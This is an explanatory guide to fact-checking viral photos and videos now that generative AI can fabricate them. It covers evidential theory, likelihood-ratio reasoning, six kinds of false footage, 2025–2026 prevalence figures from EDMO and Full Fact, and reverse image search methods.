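# Photos and Video as Evidence for Checking Viral Claims, Now That AI Can Generate Them

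## What a photo or video can prove about a claim

Photos and videos are among the main kinds of evidence in fact-checking, the work of finding out whether public claims are true. A claim that spreads widely online usually comes with a photo or video, such as one of a flooded airport or a politician in a hospital bed. Fact-checkers examine it together with the words around it. They also look for other photos and videos of the same event, because a recording by a different person often settles a question that the original could not. "Footage" here means any photo or video that someone offers as evidence for or against a claim.

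Generative AI, which can produce images, sound or video from an instruction with no camera at the scene, has changed the value of this evidence. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, reports that false pictures have become easy to make but are still slow to check. It also notes that dishonest people can easily call a true picture fake, an advantage that legal scholars have named the liar's dividend.

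### Authentication and verification

Checking a captioned photo involves three separate questions: whether a camera recorded the scene, whether the caption correctly describes what the photo shows and where and when it was taken, and whether the wider claim people share the photo to support is true.

Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph that The New York Times investigated in March 2026, which shows a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator can establish that a camera took the photograph and still not know whether the metal came from an Iranian missile, or whether it fell at that school on the day in question. Even if both were true, a post claiming that Iran had aimed at the school would need other evidence, because the fragment could also have come from a missile that missed its target or broke up in the air.

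Answering these questions takes two kinds of work. Authentication establishes that footage is what someone says it is, such as a camera recording rather than a generated image. Schellmann and colleagues compare it with Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires a party to offer enough evidence for a court to find that an item "is what the proponent claims it is". Verification establishes that the claim made with the footage is true. For the missile photograph, the reporters asked experts where the fragment came from, because they could not have learned this by examining the image file.

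Captions fall somewhere between the two. Read literally, Rule 901 covers them, because a photo of one school is not what its proponent claims if the proponent says it shows another. Schellmann and colleagues treat the remnant's origin and the day it fell as things to verify. Either way, miscaptioned footage, meaning real footage with a false date, place or description, can pass every test for AI generation because a camera recorded it. A fake picture also doesn't make the claim beside it false. Someone can generate a picture to illustrate a real flood, and a fact-checker who exposes the picture removes one piece of support for the claim without disproving it.

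### Footage as the thing checked and as the evidence

In early July 2026, a fake photograph of US senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread on social media. Detection tools eventually caught it because it carried an invisible watermark that some AI generators now embed in their output. A few days later, McConnell's office released a genuine photograph to end speculation about his health. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, report that some forensic tools found no trace of AI in the genuine photograph and others gave a low probability of it, but none could prove that the photograph was real.

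The fake photograph was the image being checked. The office offered its own photograph as evidence to check a rumour, but people had to examine that one too before they could rely on it. Footage often shifts between being evidence and being the thing checked. Showing that an image is genuine is harder than showing that it was generated. One reliable mark is enough to show that a generator made an image, but an image without such a mark could have come from a camera or from a generator that leaves none. Neither photograph showed everything people wanted to know. Exposing the fake didn't establish how ill McConnell was, and a genuine picture records only one moment.

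### Why a camera image carries special weight

People often accept a photograph of an event as proof that it happened, which they would not normally do with a drawing. Walton's *Transparent Pictures* (1984) gave a well-known but disputed explanation, that a person who looks at a photograph literally sees the thing in it, much as one sees a distant ship through a telescope. In a passage that the philosopher Edwin Martin quotes, Walton wrote that a mechanical connection like that of photography "counts as contact" with the thing itself.

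A photograph can be evidence because its subject helps cause how it looks. Cohen and Meskin (2004), in *On the Epistemic Value of Photographs*, give the example of a family portrait. If your ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, the photograph would have looked different. A realistic painting may also depend on its subject, but only through the painter's mind, so a painter who misremembers the frown will paint the wrong face. A photograph doesn't depend on the photographer's beliefs in this way. It can even contain things the photographer never noticed, such as a stranger in the background, and fact-checkers constantly use these details.

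Cohen and Meskin accept the causal point but reject the claim about literal seeing. A mirror shows where an object is in relation to the viewer, and the reflection changes as the viewer moves. A photograph stays the same wherever the viewer takes it, so it doesn't show where the scene is in relation to them. The viewer has to learn that from something else, usually a caption, which is why a false caption can mislead people about where footage was filmed.

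An AI-generated image has no causal link to the event it appears to show. Its content depends on the prompt and the model's training images, so it would look the same whether or not the event took place. Viewers may be unable to tell it from a photograph, and they will be inclined to trust it as they would a photograph.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020) argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings matter beyond the scenes they capture because they keep people honest when they give testimony. In philosophy, testimony is any case of learning something from another person's word. Rini calls recordings a "backstop" to testimony and describes two ways they serve as one.

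A recording can correct a statement already made. US President Richard Nixon denied for months any advance knowledge of the Watergate cover-up, and aides repeated the denial in public. Then a June 1972 tape from his own office revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. Nixon resigned within weeks. A recording can also help investigators check conflicting memories, as Abraham Zapruder's film of the 1963 assassination of John F. Kennedy did with the accounts of people in the crowd. But the film may also have misled them. The journalist Max Holland has argued that the first shot came before Zapruder switched on the camera, so investigators ran into contradictions when they tried to fit all three shots into the film's running time. Nobody had tampered with the film, but if Holland is right, investigators were wrong to assume that it covered the whole event.

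The other effect, which Rini thinks is more important, doesn't require anyone to play a recording. People who know they may be recorded have a reason to speak carefully, even if they are not especially honest. In 2017, after dismissing FBI director James Comey, President Donald Trump hinted on Twitter that there might be "tapes" of their conversations. He admitted a month later that he had none. Rini writes that many observers took this as support for Comey, because he must have known that recordings could surface. Rini suspects that false testimony has declined a good deal since recording became common, but supports this with cases rather than measurements.

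Deepfakes, recordings fabricated by machine-learning software, threaten both effects. Rini worries more that people will lose trust in real recordings than that they will believe fake ones. After a few public disputes over whether a famous recording is genuine, viewers could come to treat all recordings like someone's word, "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator". A politician who expects to be able to dismiss any recording has less reason to tell the truth.

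People had altered photographs for more than a century without such a collapse, but Rini gives four reasons to expect deepfakes to be different. Video grips viewers more than still photographs do. Software can produce fakes in bulk, which lets a propagandist flood a topic with contradictory versions. People have used video to check doubtful photographs, but they have nothing comparable for checking video. Finally, deepfakes can be made quickly. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, then Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that not one camera or reporter among more than 100 present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed Lewandowski doing it. The videos were persuasive partly because nobody thought a forger could make two matching ones overnight.

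### How cheap fakes change the odds

Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. Harris explains the argument in *Real Fakes* (2022) using Fallis's comparison with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and brightly patterned, and some harmless king snakes have nearly the same pattern. Where only coral snakes live, the pattern is an excellent sign of venom, but it becomes a worse sign as king snakes move in. How much information the pattern carries depends on how likely a venomous snake is to have it and how likely a harmless one is to have it. Similarly, deepfakes make it more likely that a video of an event will exist even if the event never happened, so a genuine video carries less information than it used to.

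Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fact-checker gives an alleged event a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, before seeing any footage. Footage apparently showing the event would turn up in 50% of cases where it happened and in 0.5% of cases where it did not, through staging, old clips with new captions, or fabrication. Such footage is therefore 100 times as likely to turn up if the event happened, so finding it raises the odds to 100 to 9, or a probability of about 92%. If easier faking raised the 0.5% to 5%, the same video would multiply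 the odds by 10 instead of 100, and the probability would be about 53%.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability if the event happened | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it happened, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footage, fakes rare | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 92% |
| Footage, fakes cheap | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| Footage, fakes cheap, after a check that removes nine in ten AI fakes | 50% | 0.95% | 53 | 85% |
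| No footage, fakes rare | 50% | 99.5% | 0.50 | 5.3% |
| No footage, fakes cheap | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 5.5% |

The row with the check is calculated as if AI fakes account for the entire increase of 4.5 percentage points, from 0.5 to 5, and the check passes every real recording. Removing nine-tenths of those fakes leaves 0.45 points, for a total of 0.95 with the original 0.5. In this example, authentication reverses most of the loss. Even a perfect test for AI would only bring the ratio back to 100, because it would not catch staged scenes or false captions.

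Easily made fakes barely change how much a lack of footage counts against a claim. That depends mostly on how likely a real event was to be recorded. If an incident in front of a hundred reporters would leave a recording 99% of the time, a thorough search that finds none cuts the probability that it happened from 10% to about 0.1%. Lewandowski's campaign relied on this inference, which was reasonable until the videos appeared.

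The starting odds matter as well. If a claim was already as likely as not, a likelihood ratio of 10 still makes it about 91% likely. The loss of evidential strength matters mainly for surprising claims, which need stronger footage to become probable.

There is also no single probability that a recording is fake. *Real Fakes* argues that fakes cast doubt only on recordings that resemble them in some relevant way. Most deepfakes are pornographic, and even a large number of those does little to cast doubt on a video of a politician giving a speech. Deepfakes of politicians likewise give little reason to doubt a video of a friend. The paper leaves open which similarities are relevant. For a fact-checker, the argument means estimating how often people fabricate this kind of scene about this kind of subject, rather than how many fakes exist in total.

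### Trust in the camera and trust in the people behind it

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replied that Rini is mistaken about why recordings deserve trust. A person who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it. Building on work by the philosophers Sandy Goldberg and Dominic Lopes, Habgood-Coote argues that photographs are similar. Their reliability comes from a social practice with rules about taking, editing and publishing pictures, and penalties for people who break them. Deceptive deepfakes break these rules, but so do misleading edits and old clips with new captions, which viewers already faced. On this view, deepfakes make an already imperfect source somewhat worse.

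The history in the paper gives this some support. In 1871 the portrait photographer Eugène Appert sold montages of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of that spring. He had posed actors and pasted the heads of real Communards onto their bodies. Film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898, and in the same year one magazine editor wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". By then reporters had gone from using the word as a neutral name for a technique to using it as an insult, but some photographers still used it with approval. In 1902 one told a professional association "I believe in faking". Newspaper photographers followed the reporters' example. They built a professional identity around recording facts and used "faker" against colleagues who altered pictures. Manipulation in the news became rarer, even though photographers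 still had the means to do it.

In terms of the likelihood ratio, Habgood-Coote is right that the probability of false footage was never zero, and that a rise in it is a change of degree. Fallis's argument requires only a change of degree, which can be large enough to reduce near-certainty to even odds, as in the invented example. Whether that happens in practice depends on how often people fake the kind of footage at issue.

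The reply also applies better to some footage than to other footage. A news photographer who fabricates a picture can lose a career over it, so the chance that a news photograph is fake may hardly rise when fakery becomes easy. An anonymous account that posts a clip and disappears is outside the practice and its penalties. Much viral footage comes from such accounts, and for that footage Rini's description of a recording as somebody's unsupported word seems close to the truth. Last time, the professional rules came only after decades of routine fakery, which is compatible with Rini's narrower warning that the transition would be harmful even if new habits eventually formed.

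One argument against alarm, that convincing deepfakes are hard to make, has weakened. Habgood-Coote pointed to a 2022 deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, whose head sat off-centre on its neck, and to the large image sets and technical knowledge that a good deepfake then required. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise argued that the technology was not well suited to producing believable political falsehoods. In July 2026, Schellmann and colleagues wrote that AI can generate almost anything, from photographs to entire websites, and that the results keep getting cheaper and more convincing. The argument about social practices is unaffected because it does not depend on fakes being unconvincing.

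### What pictures do to belief

Experiments suggest that people's responses to pictures have little to do with the pictures' value as evidence. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) summarises several earlier studies. People who saw fictional news with a photo, even one only loosely related to the story, were more likely to say they remembered the event than people who saw no picture, and a photo also made people more likely to share such a story. A loosely related picture is as easy to find for a false story as for a true one, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and it should not have changed anyone's view of the story.

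Viewers may also pay little attention to who published a picture. In a study by Shen and colleagues that used only fake images, people's experience with photo editing and social media predicted how credible they found an image, while most other cues, including the trustworthiness of the source, made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, viewers are neglecting the source, which is what makes a picture reliable on Habgood-Coote's account.

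Telling people where footage came from can make them trust deceptive content less, but it can also make them doubt honest content. Feng and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock social media feed and asked how much they trusted each image or video and how accurate they thought the attached claim was. Participants then rated everything again after seeing the same feed with information about who had made each item and how it had been edited. Trust in deceptive items mostly fell, especially for composites that joined parts of different pictures, but some honest items lost credibility too. When the record of origin was incomplete or invalid, participants trusted the item less and rated its claim as less accurate than when the feed showed no such problem.

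A broken record is a reason to look further into where a file came from, but neither a broken record nor an intact one shows whether the claim is true. Feng and colleagues concluded that participants were confusing the credibility of the record with that of the content, which is another form of the confusion between authentication and verification. Two of the five researchers worked at Adobe, which backs the open standard for such records, so the finding that the records can mislead people ran against their employer's interest.

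## The kinds of false footage and how common each is

A fact-checker first considers what could be wrong with a viral post's footage, because a check that exposes one kind of falsehood can miss another. Most false footage falls into six kinds, though a single post can combine several.

### Six ways footage can mislead

Miscaptioned footage takes the least effort, since the poster only has to write a false caption. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded organisation, surveys a network of European fact-checkers every month. Its *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, people passed off old photos as destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) includes an example from June, when people passed off clips of football supporters in Poland and Spain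 as Albanians protesting against a property project by Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law. The Croatian fact-checker Faktograf identified what the clips really showed.

Finding an earlier copy of the footage is the most likely way to expose a false caption. A photo that was online last year can't show yesterday's missile strike. If no earlier copy turns up, a fact-checker can compare the buildings and landscape with maps. Searching for an earlier copy also works for video-game footage. AFP reported in *'Narrative war'* (2026) that people also passed off such footage as missile strikes in the Iran war. A test for AI may find nothing in game footage, because no generative model made it.

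Staged footage is a camera recording of a performance that someone presents as a real event. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of misinformation that relies on images, video or sound, includes the 1967 Patterson–Gimlin film, which supposedly shows Bigfoot beside a river in California. Experts regard the film as a hoax, though its authenticity is still disputed. Staging is hard to expose because the footage may be unaltered and come from the place and day given in the caption. The best evidence is usually another person's recording of the same moment, or information about who made the footage and why. Accusations of staging can also be false. In June 2026, EDMO found people using AI to fabricate "proof" that Ukraine had staged attacks.

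Conventional edits change a real recording without generative AI, for example by cutting, pasting or retouching. After the Soviet official Nikolai Yezhov fell from favour, retouchers airbrushed him out of a 1937 photograph with Stalin. In 1994 *Time* magazine darkened a police photograph of O.J. Simpson for its cover, which made him look more sinister. *Newsweek* had used the same photograph on its own cover, so anyone could see the difference by comparing the two. Finding the original is still the best way to expose an edit.

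AI-edited footage is also an altered real recording, but a generative model made the changes. In January 2026 a retired US general shared an AI-edited image of US security forces shooting the protester Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. The post received more than 9 million views, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Westminster and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Some people use a model only to sharpen a blurred picture, but even that can add details that weren't in the original. Here too the original recording, or someone else's recording of the same scene, is the most useful evidence. Matching the background to a map can mislead a fact-checker in these cases, because the street may be real even when the object in someone's hand is fake.

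A real video can also carry AI-generated speech. During the 2026 World Cup, people used AI to make match commentators appear to say racist things. In a lip-sync deepfake, a model also changes the speaker's mouth movements to match the new words. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that these fakes are often easy to rebut, because a fact-checker can find the authentic video that the forger altered. A fake voice over slides or muted footage is harder to rebut because there is no original speech to compare it with. The fact-checker then has to look for a record of the statement elsewhere or ask the supposed speaker.

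The sixth kind is the fully generated scene, for which no original recording exists. In September 2026, fact-checkers found AI videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet and of an eruption of the Indonesian volcano Anak Krakatau, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026). If the generator leaves a watermark, that is the most direct way to expose such a scene. Otherwise, fact-checkers look for errors in the picture and check whether other recordings of the event exist, as they would for a real flood or eruption.

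Tracing the source can also work for generated scenes. In June 2025 the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted an aerial video of a ruined city as "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, explains in *The First AI War* that the video came from a TikTok account that regularly publishes AI-generated fantasies of destruction. A fact-checker who found that account would not need to find signs of AI in the video itself.

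### What fact checks showed up to 2023

The largest survey of how often people use these methods is now mainly of historical interest. Dufour and colleagues, a team from Google and several fact-checking organisations, analysed claims from 135,838 English-language fact checks, most from after 2016. They found the articles through ClaimReview, a standard label that fact-checkers add to their web pages so that software can recognise them. Human raters recorded whether each claim relied on an image, a video or sound. They counted a claim as relying on media only if it would disappear, become incoherent or be clearly weaker without them, so a decorative photo did not count.

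About 80% of the most recent claims involved media. Images were the most common type until video overtook them in 2022. By the end of the survey, more than 60% of the claims with media included video, so about half of all the claims fact-checkers were examining probably involved a video.

AI-generated content was rare until spring 2023, several years after deepfakes began to cause widespread alarm, and then increased sharply. The most common image manipulation was a change of context, usually an unaltered picture with a false statement about what it showed. Dufour and colleagues report that simple methods, particularly changes of context, still made up the majority when data collection ended in November 2023. Their detailed categories cover only images, so the survey is weaker evidence of how people faked videos, even at that time.

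### How common AI fakes are now

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that 24% of the fact checks Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 concerned confirmed or suspected AI content, up from 8% a year earlier.

The 24% is the share of Full Fact's checks in which AI was suspected, whether or not it was confirmed. The researchers collected 112 articles that raised the possibility of AI. In 33 of them Full Fact stated without qualification that AI was involved, and in another 13 it used a phrase such as "almost certainly". In the rest it called AI likely or possible, or did not assess the likelihood directly. If the 112 articles correspond to the 24%, Full Fact was certain or nearly certain in about 10% of its checks. Full Fact therefore overstates the study's finding in *What's the harm?* (2026) when it writes that "AI-generated false content" makes up nearly a quarter of its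 checks.

Of the 112 items, 66 were videos and 46 were still images. The suspected AI element was only in the pictures in 26 videos, only in the sound in 21, and in both in 19. Generated or altered sound was at issue in 40 of the 66 videos, so examining only the frames would often miss the fake part. Many of the audio fakes imitated Keir Starmer, then UK prime minister, announcing invented charges and restrictions, such as airport toilet fees and a tax on Christmas decorations.

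EDMO's figures cover more of Europe. The share of fact checks about content made or manipulated with AI reached a record in October 2025, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025). The share set another record in December, when EDMO (2026) counted 252 cases.

| Month | Fact checks in EDMO's count | Checks involving AI | Share |
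|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The March figure equalled a record from January 2026. The share hasn't climbed steadily since then, and seems to depend partly on the news. In March, 39% of all fact checks concerned the war with Iran, which people illustrated with many invented battle scenes. EDMO attributed the rise of four percentage points between May and June to a fashion for AI-generated videos of World Cup fans, often sexualised. The organisations that answer the questionnaire also vary from month to month, so small changes may mean little.

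### Whether miscaptioned footage is still more common

EDMO's monthly figures count AI cases but not miscaptioned footage, so the two can only be compared roughly. If 80% of claims still involve media, as in the survey by Dufour and colleagues, and 15% involve AI, as in EDMO's September count, then about 65% involve media without AI. Miscaptioned footage would outnumber AI fakes if it made up at least a quarter of that 65%, which seems likely given how common it was in 2023.

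With Full Fact's 24%, the remainder would be 56%, and miscaptioned footage would need to make up about 43% of it, which is less certain. The estimate also combines English-language checks from 2023 with European ones from 2026. It suggests that miscaptioned footage is probably still more common across Europe, though it may not be ahead at every organisation or during every event.

The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 may have been an exception. When explosions hit Tehran on 13 June, Factnameh expected the usual flood of old pictures but found none, because residents were posting so much genuine footage that nobody needed a substitute. Soon after Iran fired missiles in return, many AI-generated videos and images of ruined Israeli cities and downed fighter jets spread. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) described AI-generated content as leading the false news for the first time. But in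 the war that began in February 2026, fact-checkers found old pictures circulating alongside AI-generated ones. Searching for earlier copies exposed many of these posts, and a fact-checker who assumed that AI-generated images had replaced old ones would have skipped that step.

### Why fact checks are not a random sample

All these percentages describe what fact-checkers published, which can differ greatly from what people see online. Full Fact chooses claims that concern public debate, could affect people's lives, have spread widely or would make a useful lesson. It also checks posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged, through a programme run by Meta, which owns both. Fact-checkers often drop an investigation that proves inconclusive or finds nothing false. As Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge, the published checks therefore lean towards false claims and clear-cut cases.

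The 24% therefore doesn't measure the chance that a random viral video is AI-generated. Most genuine videos are never fact-checked, so the share of AI among all videos could be much lower. For some kinds of content, it could be higher. None of the 112 items was about sport or purported to show anyone's sexual behaviour, although most deepfakes are pornographic. The low-quality AI videos that fill many feeds may make no claim worth checking.

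A count of articles also doesn't measure how many people saw each fake. One AI-generated image in the Full Fact study, supposedly of a protest in Turkey, had more than 11 million views on X, while a fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK had about 2,000. Each counts as one item, though members of parliament discussed the second at Prime Minister's Questions. EDMO's count, by contrast, can include several articles about a single fake if fact-checkers in different countries each write about it.

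The rise at Full Fact from 8% to 24% could partly reflect greater interest in AI among its staff or readers. That is unlikely to explain all of it, since EDMO's network reported successive record highs over part of the same period. The evidence that there was a rise is stronger than the evidence of how large it was.

### How many AI fakes could do harm

A false picture may mislead people without serious consequences. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues used a model to assess whether a claim gives a substantially false impression, whether enough people believe it for it to have an effect, and whether those people have the means and motivation to act on it. Harm here means an injury that others could verify, such as violence or financial loss, so believing something false or feeling briefly angry about it does not count on its own.

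By this standard, 46 of the 112 items had substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm, and 66 had little or none. One concerning example was an image of a "migrant mob" carrying axes in a Birmingham hospital. No such incident happened, but Elon Musk shared the image and it received more than 1.7 million views. The researchers cite earlier studies in which false stories about threatening outsiders contributed to violence.

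Among the 66 items with little or no potential for harm, 24 had not convinced enough people, 19 concerned trivial subjects and 17 were only narrowly inaccurate. In the other six, the people who believed the claim had no means or no reason to act on it. The narrowly inaccurate items included a generated picture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, being led from a plane in US custody. US forces had in fact captured him, so people who believed the picture were not badly misinformed about the main event.

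View counts were a poor guide to potential harm. More than half of the 22 items with at least a million views had little or no potential to cause harm. These results are judgements about what could happen rather than measurements of actual harm. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who tested the model warned that users could reach inconsistent answers, and the team reviewed its own ratings to reduce this. The figures are most useful for deciding which fakes to check first.

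### What image and video generators can and cannot do

By late 2026, people were using generators to make photorealistic images of recognisable politicians in situations that never occurred. In September, one viral image showed the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wearing a Palestinian flag at the UN General Assembly, and another showed the late French president François Mitterrand at dinner with a Nazi official. EDMO also describes AI videos of Ukrainian men being seized for military service, which spread in many European countries, and a fabricated crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb airport. So generators can produce crowds and rough, news-like street scenes as well as posed portraits.

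They can also imitate voices well enough that experts sometimes cannot identify the fakes. Full Fact has had recordings that specialists could not classify with confidence, partly because a skilled human impersonator could have made them.

Visible errors have become rarer but have not disappeared. In a 2023 picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, which fooled many people, the hands looked wrong under magnification. Fake videos of the June 2025 war showed lorries without drivers, people who vanished mid-movement and protest signs in meaningless Hebrew-like letters. In March 2026, Full Fact examined an image of Iranian soldiers with captured US airmen in which one soldier had three hands. An audio fake from the previous month could be identified by its unnatural pauses.

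Such errors were the most common evidence of AI in the Full Fact study, though Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues write that fact-checkers now find them less often than they did three years ago. The study probably overstates how often generators still make them, because a fake with an obvious third hand is easy to expose in a published fact-check, while one without errors may end up among the inconclusive cases that fact-checkers abandon.

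An AI model can produce a convincing picture of an arrest without any information about what the prisoner wore that day, and more realistic rendering doesn't supply that information. In the picture of Maduro, the clothes differed from those in verified images of him in custody. A forger can avoid that mistake by giving the model a genuine photograph, but only after one exists. In the first hours after an event, the forger has to guess at details that later recordings may contradict.

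## Saving the post and tracing footage to its source

A fact-checker should save a viral post before examining its footage, because the author can edit or delete the post at any time. The next step is to find out where the footage first appeared and who recorded it.

### Saving the post and writing down the claim

A fact-checker archives a post by asking an independent service, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, to store a dated copy of the page. Readers can open that copy themselves, which makes it better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone could have altered. Some social media sites block archiving services, so fact-checkers also take a screenshot showing the account name, date and web address, and download the photo or video.

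The copy in the post is often low quality. Platforms usually compress uploads, and most remove the EXIF data (details a camera stores in a photo file, such as the date and time), as Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych note in *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024). A larger copy from elsewhere may make a street sign legible, and the original file may still have its metadata, including any signed record of its history. A fact-checker who finds a better copy should also keep the one from the post, since that is what its audience saw.

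Writing down the exact claim keeps the check focused on it. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), a guide for the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, describes an X post with a photo of soldiers pointing guns. The caption said that the Lebanese army and Hezbollah had just captured several towns in northern Israel, including Zarit. A reverse image search, which uses an image to find other copies online, led to a Reuters photo dated 21 May 2023 of Hezbollah members at a military exercise. The caption was partly right about who the soldiers were but wrong about the date and the event. The old photo didn't show whether anyone had captured Zarit in 2026, so checking that needed separate evidence.

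### How image matching works

Most reverse image search engines accept only still images, so a fact-checker has to extract frames from a video, which free tools can do. The browser extension in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) extracts frames and also compares images with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have exposed. It helps to choose a sharp frame from each shot, preferably one showing a distinctive building or sign.

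Saving a photo again changes the file even if the picture looks the same, so a search engine can't find copies by looking for identical files. Image-matching systems instead calculate a compact numerical fingerprint from the picture's appearance. A common method, pHash, shrinks the image to a small greyscale square and measures its broad patterns of light and dark, ignoring fine detail. It turns 64 of these measurements into bits, each a one or a zero depending on whether the measurement is above or below the median. The system then compares two fingerprints by counting the bits that differ.

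distance = number of differing bits ÷ total number of bits

Identical fingerprints have a distance of 0, while those of unrelated images have a distance of about 0.5 because each bit has roughly an even chance of matching. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, altered 250,000 photos in several ways and measured how much their fingerprints changed.

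| Images compared using pHash | Average distance | Differing bits out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original and heavily compressed copy | 0.005 | Less than 1 |
| Original and copy with 5% cropped from each side | 0.17 | About 11 |
| Original and mirror image | 0.49 | About 31 |
| Two unrelated photos | About 0.5 | About 32 |

Re-encoding therefore defeats a search for identical files but hardly affects this kind of fingerprint. Mirroring changes the fingerprint so much that the copy seems to be an unrelated picture. Cropping falls in between, and a system can recognise more cropped copies only by accepting looser matches. If it accepted up to 11 differing bits, and each bit of an unrelated image's fingerprint had an even chance of differing, about one unrelated image in 20 million would match by chance. Each search of an index of ten billion images would then return about 500 false matches.

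Longer fingerprints reduce chance matches, but cropping remains a problem. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's 256-bit system, found that it matched resized or converted images nearly perfectly but did much worse with rotated or cropped ones. Public search engines don't fully disclose their methods and may handle more changes than these systems. A fact-checker can improve the odds of a match by searching again with the image flipped, with its borders removed, or with only one distinctive part of the scene.

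### Searching in several engines

An engine can only find pages it has indexed, and engines index different parts of the web. Tonglet and colleagues ran Google's image search on photos that fact-checkers had traced to earlier copies, and it returned usable pages with a matching image for 66.2% of them. Their software couldn't read most social media posts, so a person would probably have done better. Running the same image through TinEye, Yandex and Bing as well takes only a few minutes.

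Videos are harder to trace than photos. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a test set of 222 manipulated videos and submitted 16 frames from each to Google Lens, Google's image search tool. The results included the original for only 26% of the videos. AI models that searched with words found between 23% and 60% of the originals, depending on the model. Search engines index a video's cover image more reliably than the frames inside it, whereas its title or description often names the people, place or event.

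When an image search fails, fact-checkers can search using words that describe the scene. Tonglet and colleagues did this with a photo of a military convoy in a dry, mountainous landscape that suggested the Horn of Africa. They searched for "soldiers convoy war ethiopia tigray truck", and the tenth result was the same photo on Getty Images, with a full caption.

A search result is only a lead until someone has opened the page and compared the images. *EviScene* (2026) describes an AI system for checking images that is instructed to treat reverse image search results as "unverified candidates". The system is also instructed to distinguish a search that ran properly and found no match from one that failed because a page or tool was inaccessible. People should make the same distinction, because a failed search provides no evidence about the footage.

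Many results also repeat the false claim. In *From Verification to Amplification* (2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues took 95 misleading images from fact checks published in August and September 2024 and searched for each one on Google over the following 15 days. On the pages listing exact matches, 37.2% of the results repeated the falsehood, 27.7% debunked it and 32.1% were irrelevant. Debunking pages outnumbered repetitions only in the top position. The results were best about seven to ten days after the fact check appeared. They are probably worse in the first hours of a rumour, before anyone has published a fact check.

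These figures are a better guide to what a casual reader will see than to how useful the search is to a fact-checker. Lin and colleagues counted a page as relevant only if it contained the image and discussed the same issue as the fact check. By that rule, the Reuters page showing the Hezbollah exercise would apparently count as irrelevant to a claim about capturing Zarit, even though it establishes where the photo came from.

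### Finding the earliest copy: the Tianjin explosion

A search often returns dozens of copies. The oldest is usually the most informative because, if its upload date is reliable, the footage can't have been recorded after that date, though it could be much older.

On 1 March 2026, an X user posted a video of a huge explosion, which people linked to the war in Iran. PolitiFact traced it to the August 2015 chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China. Tuquero shows a frame from the post beside one from a video the BBC uploaded on 14 August 2015.

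A reader can check a video like this by running a screenshot of it through Google and TinEye. Tuquero recommends looking for copies from before February 2026, when the war began. If one turns up, the reader should play both videos and compare the camera position, the buildings and the way the fireball develops, because two explosions at night can look alike in a single frame. If the recordings match, the video is at least as old as the earlier copy. The BBC's copy was online more than ten years before the war, so the video can't show an attack in 2026.

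This reasoning doesn't depend on who filmed the explosion, whether the BBC's copy was the first, or what a test for AI would find.

Dates can expose staged footage too. During floods in the Indian state of Assam in July 2026, a video circulated that supposedly showed victims' bodies. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) reports that a reverse image search led to an Instagram creator who had uploaded it with a laughing emoji on 3 July, more than two weeks before the floods began. The same account regularly posted staged dramatic scenes.

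### Contacting the person who recorded it

The person who shared a video is often not the one who filmed it. An early copy may lead to the account of whoever did, and a fact-checker can then ask them where they were standing, what happened before and after the clip, and whether they can send the original file. Open questions work better than asking someone to confirm the caption. Someone who was there can often supply other photos or a longer recording, which a person who only downloaded the clip will struggle to do.

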